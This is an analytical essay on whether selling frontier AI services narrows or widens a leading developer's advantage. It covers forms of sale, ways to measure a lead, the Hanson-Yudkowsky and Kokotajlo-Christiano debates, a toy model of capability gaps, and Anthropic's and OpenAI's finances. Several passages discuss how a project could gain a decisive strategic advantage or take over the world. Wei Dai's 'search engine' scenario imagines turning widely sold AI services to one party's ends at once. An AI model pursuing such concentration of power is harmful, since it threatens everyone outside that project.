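# Does selling frontier AI services spread the leader's advantage to its customers?

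## What is being sold and what counts as a lead

A frontier AI service is paid use of one of the most capable AI models, run on computers that the seller controls. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell such services to consumers, businesses, governments and other software companies. A company with the best model could instead keep it for its own research and ventures. Selling earns money that buys computing power for the next model, but it also gives some of the leader's capabilities to customers, some of whom are competitors. Whether a sale narrows or widens the lead depends on who buys, what form the sale takes, and what "lead" means.

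A bank, an allied government and a competing AI developer might all start buying the same model at the same time and price. The bank can now check every loan contract it holds instead of only a sample, and it can have decades-old software rewritten. The government can search its own networks for security holes and work through far more foreign-language material than its translators could. The developer can have the model write training code and debug experiments. It can also save the model's answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation.

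All of them get uplift, meaning a gain in output or research speed that doesn't require understanding how the model works. Only the developer is likely to become better at making AI as a result. Any flow of the leader's know-how to others counts as leakage, whether through sales, publications, departing staff or theft. Customers who buy the same services at the same price can receive very different amounts of that know-how.

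### Weights, tokens and computing power

A model of this kind is a computer program built around its weights, the very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text and practice tasks through the model and adjusts the weights. Inference means running the finished model to get an answer. Anyone who holds the weights can run or alter the model without asking the developer. Customers of a frontier AI service never get the weights; they send text to the seller's computers, which send back an answer.

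Sellers usually bill software customers by the token, a fragment of text that averages somewhat less than a word. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, its top public model, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). At those prices, the bank pays one dollar to send in a loan file of 100,000 tokens, roughly 75,000 words, and get back a 5,000-token memo.

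Training and inference run on largely the same chips, so research and sales compete for them. Computing time used on the bank's loan files can't be used for experiments, though the bank's payments also help buy more chips. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

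Google may have run into this conflict as a seller of chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis argued in July 2026 that Google had left its own model training short of computing power by leasing Anthropic up to a million processors with no clause for taking them back, according to the Taiwanese outlet 台灣產經新聞網's *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026). This is one firm's explanation for Google's slump, which could have had other causes. The slump didn't last, and by October Google was closer to the frontier than at any time since February, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

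### Forms of sale, from least to most revealing

A leader reveals least when it sells only a result, such as a drug candidate or an audit of a company's software, because the customer has no access to the model. Finished products such as chatbots and coding assistants reveal a bit more, because the customer chooses the questions, but the seller still controls the interface, the instructions behind it and the usage limits. When the contract ends, the customer keeps the documents, code and answers it already has, and its staff keep their experience of working with the tool.

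With metered access, the customer's own software sends requests over a network interface (an API) and the customer pays for the amount processed. OpenAI sells the same models through the API and in its products ChatGPT Work and Codex, according to its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. An API customer can send millions of automated requests, record every answer and build a business on the model. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes the makers of Devin, a coding agent that competes with OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex. They were building the model into Devin on launch day. If OpenAI cut them off, they would still have the software they wrote around the model, their internal tests and whatever logs they had kept. They could switch to another company's model, probably with worse results for a while.

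In a customised deployment, the seller's engineers go to the customer and connect the model to its databases, split the work into steps the model can handle, write tests for the output, and sometimes tune a version of the model on the customer's data. The customer can pick up a lot of practical knowledge that nobody writes in a manual, such as which tasks to give a model whole and which to check line by line. If the customer later loses the service, it keeps the connections, the tests and the employees who watched experts do the job, but it loses the tuned weights if they were on the seller's machines. The engineers also learn from the customer, for example how a bank's credit department works.

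Hosting the model in the customer's country changes who has physical and legal power over the machines. The effect depends largely on who owns and administers the chips. If the seller keeps administrator access, it can shut the model off, but the host country still has a building, a power supply, perhaps the chips, and some people who know how to run a data centre. That leaves it with much more than a bank whose API account has been cancelled, because the same chips may run another developer's model. The weights are also on the host's territory, where a determined government might try to seize them.

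Licensed weights are at the far end of the scale of what is sold. The buyer has a working copy, and if relations break down, the seller has only the contract to rely on. Open-weight models go a step beyond a licence. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* explains that their developers make the core parameters public, so anyone can download, run and build on them. But weights don't include the training data or the code that produced them, and they don't improve when the seller releases its next model.

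This ranking is based on what each form exposes, but who the buyer is can easily matter more. A rival developer with an API account may learn more about building AI than a bank would from a full set of weights.

### Three measures of a lead

A capability gap is how much better the leader's AI is than a follower's at one moment. The research group Epoch AI publishes a common scale for measuring it, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. A time lead is how long a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. One can convert roughly between the two using the frontier's rate of progress. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

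For example, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 on its release in July 2026, when the best public model scored 162.5. At a rate of 14 points a year, that gap of about five points is a lag of a bit over four months. The dates show the same lag, since OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed Kimi K3's score on 5 March, 133 days earlier.

Lags estimated from score gaps don't always match lags measured by the calendar. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones since January by an average of 8 points, which converts to almost seven months, but the average calendar lag was four months. One likely reason is that the frontier advances in jumps. If the leader jumps from 150 to 156, a follower that later scores 151 and one that scores 156 are both matched to the date of that jump. Calendar estimates also give only the age of the leader's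 equivalent model, and the follower may need more or less time than that to make the same progress.

The remaining measure is the leader's share of the world's resources, above all computing power, but also money, energy and skilled people. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of global AI computing power has landed in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China. Those figures track where the chips are, which isn't quite the same as who uses them. Companies can hold such shares too. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of the world's usable AI computing power by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*.

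A sale can move these measures in different directions. Suppose a seller has 60 units of economic and research capacity, its customer has 40, and the sale raises their combined capacity by a fifth, to 120. The change in the seller's relative power depends on how the two split the gain.

| | Seller | Customer | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Customer gains most | 66 | 54 | 55% |
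| Both grow by a fifth | 72 | 48 | 60% |
| Seller gains most | 78 | 42 | 65% |

Everyone ends up with more in every case, but the seller's share rises only if the seller grows by a larger percentage than the customer. If both grow by a fifth, the seller's share stays at 60% while the gap between them grows from 20 units to 24. People who agree on all the facts of that sale could therefore still disagree about whether the lead grew.

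If the example also includes a hostile country that has 50 units and buys nothing, the seller's lead over that country grows from 10 units to 16 as the seller goes from 60 to 66, even when the customer gains most. Selling to an ally can therefore narrow the seller's lead over the ally and widen its lead over an adversary, provided the ally doesn't pass on what it got.

How much shares matter compared with totals depends partly on how a race in AI could end. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. If a lead of that size is within reach, a customer's extra 14 units matter much less than whether anyone gains that lead. If it isn't, the extra units are most of what matters. The speed of progress also matters, because a three-month lead is worth 3.5 index points at the recent pace and 14 points if progress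 runs four times as fast.

### The measured gaps in late 2026

The gaps among the top developers are small and don't last. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index when it was released on 9 November, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is a gap of about four months' progress at the average pace. By 17 November OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists it and Fable 5.2 as the two models at the top of the index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, three points behind the best models of that month. The gap was larger for xAI and Meta, whose newest models in July scored about 154, roughly eight points or seven months behind the frontier at the time.

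Who leads also depends on the test. Artificial Analysis's index ranks Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance, but calls it bad at software engineering. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, showed the same split, setting a record in mathematics but trailing Claude Fable 5.1 by three points on software (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do a job well. Hong tried six models, including the top two, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

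Open-weight models trail closed ones by months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap as the time since a public closed model first reached each open model's score on an Artificial Analysis index. On 3 December the gap was 93 days for the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon Ergo. By this measure, a Chinese developer is about three months behind the closed frontier, while the United States has roughly seven times China's computing power. Quoting only the time gap or only the computing gap gives a very partial picture of the lead.

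In some fields the lag is longer. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart report six to seven months, and the British government's AI institute found four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The lag also depends on the test. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, found across 17 benchmarks that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private figure is probably the better guide to the lag a buyer would notice.

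All of these estimates compare publicly available models. Raschka points out that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the leader is holding back a much stronger model, its real lead is longer than any of these estimates.

### What a judge of a sale has to find out

Whether a sale spreads the leader's advantage depends partly on what each side gains. The payment adds to the seller's lead only to the extent that it becomes chips, researchers and better models, and the computing power used to serve the customer must be subtracted. The buyer's gain depends on which activity the service improves, and a bank that processes loans faster may pay the same amount as a developer that runs experiments faster. It also matters what the buyer can copy, from saved answers and working methods to the model weights, and whether it has the people and chips to use what it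 copies. Finally, the answer depends on who can end the arrangement, how quickly, and what each side would still have immediately afterwards.

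## The argument over hoarding and selling, with a simple model

In late 2008, long before any company had a frontier AI service to sell, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long exchange of blog posts about whether an AI leader would trade its advances or hoard them. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts.

Their main disagreement was about speed. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve itself far beyond everything else. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the two men's predictions, quotes him as expecting this to take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". But they kept returning to trade, because one project can get far ahead of everyone else only if its improvements don't spread.

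### Hanson's case for trade

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. It might sell a few minor patents, but it would keep its main improvements to itself and use its tools to build better tools. It would reveal itself only when its costs were low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this could work.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He was right about a great deal, but his team still lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Hoarding therefore has a disadvantage besides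 lost revenue. A developer that kept its coding model in-house would never see how a million outside programmers use it and where it fails.

Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the rest. The margin grows if past wins help a firm win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if firms buy inputs from each other, because suppliers then share the winner's gains. It also shrinks if information leaks, and if competitors share enough standards to understand what leaks. Hanson thought information leaking more easily was the main reason winners had smaller leads in farming and industry than in earlier transitions, such as the origin of life. He based this on his reading of history and didn't try to measure it.

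In the post "Total Tech Wars", Hanson warned that hoarding can be self-fulfilling. If a group believes its rivals want total victory, it will refuse to share anything with them. The rivals will notice and do the same, and a real war begins. He was thinking mainly of brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. He wanted the firms developing it to seek profits and let themselves depend on each other, because they expected other firms to do the same. "Friendly Projects vs. Products" adds a remedy from the board game Imperial, whose players are bankers rather than countries. A banker whose country is threatened can fight or buy control of the country making the threat. AI projects could likewise buy shares in each other, share information, or merge. Buying services gives a customer a weaker stake than owning shares would, since the customer benefits from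 the leader's progress without owning any of it.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky thought the value of sharing depended on the technology. If progress is smooth enough, nobody gets far ahead even when everybody hoards. If it's somewhat steeper, a hoarder can pull away by compounding its gains, but sharing prevents this because each participant contributes only a small part of the total progress. If there are sudden jumps, or improvements that are naturally hard to share, one participant may become able to take over the world even after years of honest trade. A participant could also leave the arrangement, keep following everyone else's open research, and build up private advantages.

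He argued that the kind of self-fulfilling war Hanson described could happen only in the somewhat steep case. He thought nanotechnology probably fit that case, but that AI had cliffs. Hanson replied that anyone who considers AI far more winner-take-all than every earlier technology needs a very good argument, and that he had not yet heard one.

Yudkowsky made part of that argument a few days later, in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality". He pointed out that nobody writing an AI program in 2008 could buy ready-made learned knowledge and plug it in. Even two copies of the same program that had learned about apples separately would store that knowledge in different forms and need a common language to trade it. An AI would find it much easier to rewrite its own code than to sell the change to an AI with different code. Improvements, and the further improvements they made possible, would therefore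 stay where they were made.

In "Shared AI Wins", Hanson answered that most young technologies look like this. Inventors try ideas such as steam-powered cars and pneumatic mail, and then the industry settles on a standard. He argued that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share improvements. He also dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture.

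Large language models count against that last claim, since they learn most of what they know from ordinary human writing. But Hanson was closer to right about standards. The leading developers now use closely related designs, so a researcher who changes employers can bring a training technique that still works. Several developers are also within months of each other, which is closer to his picture than to one project getting far ahead of the rest.

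A customer doesn't need a compatible design to use a model. The bank from the earlier example sends text and gets text back, and a competitor needs only a model's outputs to distil it. This weakens Yudkowsky's case for a barrier to trade, but it doesn't prove Hanson right. His optimism depends on trade spreading know-how as well as benefits, and a bank can buy the benefits for years without learning how to build a model.

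### Kokotajlo's hoarders

The argument resumed in 2019, this time about a slower kind of AI progress. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expected something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people assumed that this "soft takeoff" would leave plenty of projects close together. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, put the chance at 30% or more that a single project would still gain the ability to take over the world.

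In his model, each project discovers innovations at its own rate and decides whether to publish each one. It can use everything public plus its own private stock. Suppose there are 1,000 public innovations, the leader has kept another 100 private, and the runner-up has kept 10. The leader can then use 1,100 and the runner-up 1,010. If having more innovations also speeds up discovery, this gap keeps growing. The leader can pull ahead even if the rest of the world combined discovers far more, because no single competitor can use as much as the leader can.

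Kokotajlo used military history to estimate the size of lead needed. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he judged that a great power 30 years ahead of the rest during the industrial era could have conquered the world. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead would be 0.3 to 3 years. He called this an argument by analogy and said he was no historian.

His scenario depends heavily on the multiplier. A one-year lead narrows to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, implying progress 30 to 300 times as fast. At the multiplier of 10 to 100 he started from, six months would be worth only 5 to 50 years, and for most of that range it is unclear whether the lead would be enough.

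Leaks or a lack of money could stop a hoarder. Kokotajlo expected leaks to speed up much less than research, because leaks depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. England failed to keep its early industrial machinery secret, but Kokotajlo thought a whole economy was much leakier than a single AI project. DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept covering the losses. A leading project might survive that way for about five years.

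### Christiano's objection and the search engine model

Christiano objected that besides publishing or hoarding an innovation, firms can keep it private and charge others to use it. A seller spends the money on developing more innovations, while a project that refuses to sell has less to spend on computing power and on other people's technology, and falls behind. He thought this would hold until the seller made up a large fraction of the world economy, apart from complications such as leaks, spying and market frictions. The present question is mostly about how big those complications are.

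He also thought AI progress came more from computing power, energy and data than from a few brilliant people talking to each other. The more that's true, the more a leader loses by refusing to sell.

Kokotajlo replied that projects had run for years on investors' money. But this gets harder as the economy speeds up. If the budgets of AI companies that sell are tripling every year, a backer who can match their spending today will cover only a ninth of it in two years with the same money. Kokotajlo accepted that a hoarder's lead would shrink along with its relative funding. As a solution, he suggested that a government could tax the booming economy and give the money to a secret project, so that the project's budget would grow with everyone else's sales.

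Another reader questioned the comparison with great powers, because a project spending a billion dollars a year was about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy and would have to double about seventeen times to match it. Anthropic's spending of nearly $10 billion a quarter is closer to a three-thousandth, which still leaves more than eleven doublings. Kokotajlo replied to the reader that income is a poor guide to conquest, since Cortés ruled Mexico within three years of landing with a tiny force. That's a fair point about conquest, but a company still has to pay for its chips.

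Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI risk, proposed a "search engine" model in *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas* (2019). In this model, a company sells AI services, keeps the technology behind them secret, and spends the revenue on research. Google has sold the benefits of its search algorithms for decades without handing over the algorithms. In the discussion with Kokotajlo, Dai added that the company could try to stop customers from using its services for AI research.

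Dai saw two routes from there to a decisive strategic advantage. The company might build up enough technology and resources to win an open war against the rest of the world. Or the services it sells might already be doing so much of the world's thinking that it could turn them all to its own ends at once. The company could strengthen its position by offering AI chief executives that coordinate fairly with every other company that hires one, so that each new customer makes the service more valuable to the others. On this view, customers can become both more capable and more dependent on the leader.

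Kokotajlo liked the idea of making money without giving away secrets, but he doubted that selling products would ever be enough to take over the world, because a company that successful would attract attention and somebody would nationalise, tax or copy it. The comparison with search is also weaker than it looks, because a page of search results reveals little about how Google ranks websites, whereas a rival can train directly on an AI model's answers.

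### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

About a year and a half later Kokotajlo withdrew a central part of his argument. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. ("DSA" is short for decisive strategic advantage.)

If a leader has 100 hoarded ideas and a follower has 10, the leader is 90 ideas ahead. A follower that gains 30 ideas a year needs three years to reach the leader's current level. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, the follower gains 300 ideas a year and needs less than four months. The leader still has all its ideas, but it would need to be 900 ahead to keep its three-year lead.

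Kokotajlo compares AI projects that all hoard everything to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them keeps growing, but the second car stays three seconds behind. More realistically, a leader might make 10% of its new discoveries itself and get the other 90% from public research. Then it's as if a strong wind were providing 90% of the front car's acceleration and pushing the other car just as hard. The distance still grows slightly, but the time between the cars shrinks dramatically.

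So faster general progress shortens time leads automatically. For a project that contributes only a small part of that progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead would have been during the twentieth century. In his review, Kokotajlo still thought that a corporation doing 30% of the relevant research at the start would probably get a decisive advantage. He was also surprised that Christiano had agreed that a major nation could pull ahead and win a war, and had disagreed only about smaller entities such as companies.

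A reader then asked whether the power to take over the world would depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and said he'd like to see data on it. It would take more than this to rescue the original argument.

If conquest takes as many ideas as the twentieth century produced in 30 years, a project that starts with three years' worth still has to increase its stock tenfold. But the choice of measure does matter to a seller, because the same sale can increase its lead in capability while shortening its lead in time.

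### An illustrative model of the gap

A small model can put these arguments together. It is illustrative only, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic rather than estimated from data. Let the capability gap be

G = ln(leader/follower),

where ln is the natural logarithm and "leader" and "follower" stand for each side's level of AI capability. A gap of 0 means that they're level, and a gap of 0.5 means that the leader has about 1.65 times the follower's capability. The gap changes at the rate

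dG/dt = (a + s) − (b + u) − kG.

Here a and b are the growth rates the leader and the follower would have on their own. Sales revenue adds s to the leader's growth, and using the service adds uplift u to the follower's. The last term is leakage, which is proportional to the gap because a follower far behind has more to learn. If k is 0.4, leakage alone closes the gap at 40% a year.

The gap stops changing when leakage exactly offsets the leader's faster growth, which happens at

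G = (a + s − b − u)/k.

From then on both sides grow at the leader's rate, so the time lead is the gap divided by a + s.

Suppose a is 1.0 a year and b is 0.8, so the leader's capability multiplies by about 2.7 each year and the follower's by about 2.2. Without sales, the gap grows by 0.2 a year before leakage. With k at 0.4, leakage reduces the gap by 0.2 a year once it reaches 0.5, so it stops growing and the follower stays half a year behind.

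Now the leader starts selling. Revenue adds 0.3 to its growth and uplift adds 0.1 to the follower's, so the leader gains 0.4 a year on the follower, not counting leakage, twice as much as before. The outcome depends on how much the sales increase leakage.

| | Leakage (k) | Steady gap | Leader's capability relative to follower's | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sales | 0.4 | 0.50 | 1.65 times | 0.50 years |
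| Sales, no extra leakage | 0.4 | 1.00 | 2.72 times | 0.77 years |
| Sales, some extra leakage | 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.95 times | 0.51 years |
| Sales, leakage doubles | 0.8 | 0.50 | 1.65 times | 0.38 years |
| Sales, leakage more than doubles | 1.0 | 0.40 | 1.49 times | 0.31 years |

Dai's search engine company is in the row with no extra leakage, where selling is clearly better by both measures. At a k of 1.0, selling is clearly worse. Selling widens the capability gap if k is below 0.8, but it lengthens the time lead only if k is below about 0.62. At 0.7, selling widens the capability gap but shortens the time lead by about three weeks.

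The model also shows why Kokotajlo cared whether leaks would speed up along with research. In the case without sales, suppose both sides' own growth becomes ten times as fast. If leakage also speeds up tenfold, the gap stays at 0.5 but the time lead falls from six months to 18 days. If leakage stays at its old pace, the time lead remains six months and the gap rises to 5, which would give the leader almost 150 times the follower's capability. One of Kokotajlo's readers had argued that leaks and spying would lag behind research. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but wasn't sure it would help enough.

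### What the model leaves out

The model has only one follower, which is also the customer. A real leader sells mostly to banks, hospitals and software companies that aren't trying to catch up with it. If those sales add 0.3 to the leader's growth and give a rival no uplift or extra leakage, the gap over that rival rises to 1.25 and the time lead to almost a year. But know-how can reach a rival through another customer's account, so a rival that buys nothing may still benefit from the leader's sales.

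The model also includes only one seller, which makes refusing to sell look better than it often is. A customer that the leader turns away can go to another developer whose AI is almost as good. If the follower got its uplift of 0.1 that way, the leader that refused to sell would have a gap of only 0.25 and a time lead of three months. That is worse than every row in the table, including the one where leakage more than doubles. The competing developer would also have the revenue.

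The model ignores limits and delays in growth. Revenue takes time to become computing power, because someone has to make the chips and find electricity for them. If k rises to 0.6 and uplift begins at once, but the extra growth takes a year to arrive, the gap falls from 0.5 to 0.35 during that year and takes about another year to return to 0.5. A seller that judged the policy after twelve months would conclude that it had failed, even though the gap eventually settles at 0.67. Growth may also slow near the frontier if the easier discoveries come first, which would help the follower.

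Finally, the model has no point at which a lead becomes decisive. If a gap of 0.6 were enough to take over the world, a leader that sold nothing would never reach it, because its gap would stay at 0.5. A leader that sold with k at 0.6 would pass it after about a year and a half. If taking over instead required a time lead of 0.6 years, neither leader would reach it.

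## What sales revenue adds to the seller's lead

In the last section's model, sales add 0.3 a year to the leader's growth by assumption. A real seller must first spend revenue on serving its customers, and only the rest can go to research. Anthropic published detailed accounts in the autumn of 2026 because it was about to sell shares to the public, so its figures are the best available. OpenAI has published much less, and most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from the press.

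### Where a dollar of sales goes

Sacra's *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion from July to September 2026 and spent $9.86 billion, or 58 cents per dollar of revenue, on compute and infrastructure. That spending covers research as well as answering customers. SemiAnalysis estimates an 85% margin on answering customers, according to 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, which implies a cost of about 15 cents per dollar. Together, these figures suggest that roughly 43 cents per dollar goes to research and other uses of compute and infrastructure.

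| Use of each dollar of revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Cents |
|---|---|
| Computing to serve customers (SemiAnalysis's margin) | 15 |
| Training, experiments and other computing (the remainder) | 43 |
| Matching employees' charitable donations (no cash spent) | 12 |
| Everything else, including staff and cloud partners' fees | 33 |
| Total | 103 |

The total is above 100 because Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company blamed mainly the donation charges and $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating margin of 15%, leaving out the donations and employees' stock pay.

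The 43 cents left for research and other computing matter most for the lead. They come to about $7.3 billion in three months, but this figure is a remainder, so any error in the cost of serving customers changes it by the same amount. If serving cost 30 cents instead of 15, the remainder would be 28 cents, or $4.8 billion. Some of the remainder may also go to idle machines and to serving users who don't pay.

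An extra dollar of sales helps the seller more than the average dollar does, because the seller doesn't need to train another model for each new customer. SemiAnalysis puts the gross margin on additional revenue at nearly 90%.

That is before any payment to a cloud partner. Many customers buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which take a fee. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) reports that these marketplaces carried 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and kept about 16% of the sales they handled. At that rate, a dollar spent through a marketplace leaves Anthropic about 69 cents after the fee and the cost of serving. The marketplaces still carry more than 40% of its revenue, but Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays each partner. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) criticises this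 omission, which matters here because Google also develops a competing model, so some of the money Anthropic earns from sales strengthens a rival.

OpenAI's customers cover much less of its costs. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. That is $2.60 in costs for each dollar of revenue. These figures come from audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in November, so it was still spending about two dollars for each dollar of revenue.

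The two companies also count revenue differently. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a developer's model, and the cloud company keeps $16 and passes $84 to the developer. A developer that counts gross reports $100 of revenue and $16 of expenses, while one that counts net reports $84 of revenue.

In September 2026 several outlets reported annualised revenue of $70 billion for OpenAI, but Axios later found that this figure had been adjusted upward to match Anthropic's method, which counts revenue gross. The unadjusted figure was about $50 billion. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue was $80 billion by the end of October. Ignoring the month between the estimates, OpenAI's revenue is 38% below Anthropic's on the unadjusted figure, but only about 13% below on the adjusted figure, which is the comparable one.

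### Cash, investors and long contracts

Sales can pay for research directly. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, even after paying for research computing. The company has raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it in October, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If Anthropic had kept Claude to itself, it would have saved perhaps $5 billion in serving costs over those nine months, but it would have needed nearly $14 billion from other sources for the rest of its computing.

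Anthropic has only recently begun to earn more than it spends on compute and infrastructure. For every dollar of that spending, it earned about 40 cents in early 2025 and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). The figure fell to $1.72 in the third quarter.

Sales also let the seller raise money from investors while giving up a smaller share of the company. In September 2025 investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion, when its sales were running at just over $5 billion a year. By May 2026 its sales were running at above $47 billion a year and its valuation was $965 billion. Anthropic raised $65 billion at that valuation by giving up about 7% of the company, and raising the same sum at the September valuation would have required giving up more than a third.

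The public offering in November was larger still. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed on 17 November offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Two days later the offering was 980 million shares at $83, worth about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported. That would pay for two years of computing at the third quarter's rate, although a small part of the money went to existing shareholders.

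But investors were rewarding expectations as well as sales. They valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, when its sales pace was about $24 billion a year and it was losing money heavily. Some also had another reason to invest. Large cloud companies provided $15 billion of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May, and a cloud company that rents computers to Anthropic can profit from that business even if its Anthropic shares do badly.

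Finally, a company with large sales can sign contracts for computing years ahead. A developer building a data centre for a single tenant needs to believe that the tenant will still be paying in ten years. By the autumn Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, with half of it due before 2031. It told investors that computing costs significantly more under short-term deals than under its long contracts, and short-term deals made up half of its third-quarter computing bill. Committing early therefore buys more computing for the same money, and may also take capacity that a competitor wanted.

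Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out the risk that Anthropic's bills are fixed while its customers can leave. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September, while its customer contracts cover only $13.8 billion of future revenue. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion in seven of its computing contracts and finds that it can't cancel 70% of that amount. In the discussion that 许 reports, a SemiAnalysis analyst was less worried, because Anthropic can leave some of its other deals after 90 days and has far more revenue to support its commitments than OpenAI had when it committed to $1.4 trillion.

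Fixed bills also make it harder to turn customers away. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its usage policy or commercial terms. That's roughly $2 billion. A seller that needs the money for next year's data centres has a reason to delay closing those accounts.

### What the seller learns from its customers

Selling also lets a developer see how outsiders use its model, and there is good evidence that this once helped a lot. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's models mainly on requests that customers had typed into a test page, and paid workers to write and rank answers. People preferred the resulting model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. But much of the gain came from the workers'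 judgements, which a company can buy without having any customers.

Comparing today's developers gives evidence against the idea that having more users adds much to a developer's lead. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, and Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. Anthropic had roughly 40 million customers, yet its model set the record on Epoch AI's index in November. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Anthropic's customers do a lot of programming and office work, and an AI developer probably learns more from a failed software project than from a request for a recipe.

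Collecting data can also reduce sales. Mowshowitz lists Fable's data retention issues among the reasons for Anthropic's weak third quarter, and Sacra notes that American companies hosting the open model Kimi K3 advertise that they keep no data. A seller may therefore learn least from its most valuable customers. Sellers can also learn by sending engineers to work with customers, and Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 people for such work by the end of 2027. Usage data probably help a seller fit its products to customers' work more than they help it make a more capable model.

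### Selling an hour of computing or using it

A developer with a spare hour of computing can use it for research now, or sell it and buy more computing later. If an hour costs c and sells for R, a developer that spends all the revenue on research computing gets R/c hours of it after T years.

Those hours are worth less because they come later. Let g be the rate at which research computing loses strategic value by being delayed, so that an hour that arrives after T years is worth e^(−gT) of an hour today. Selling wins if

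(R/c) × e^(−gT) > 1, or R/c > e^(gT).

Suppose an hour of computing sells for twice its cost and the new computing arrives after a year. Selling is then better if e^g is less than 2, so the break-even g is ln 2, or about 0.69. At that rate, research computing loses half its value in a year, so two hours next year are worth one hour now. If it loses only a third of its value, the two later hours are worth 1.33 hours now and the developer should sell. If it loses two thirds, they are worth 0.67 and the developer should keep the hour.

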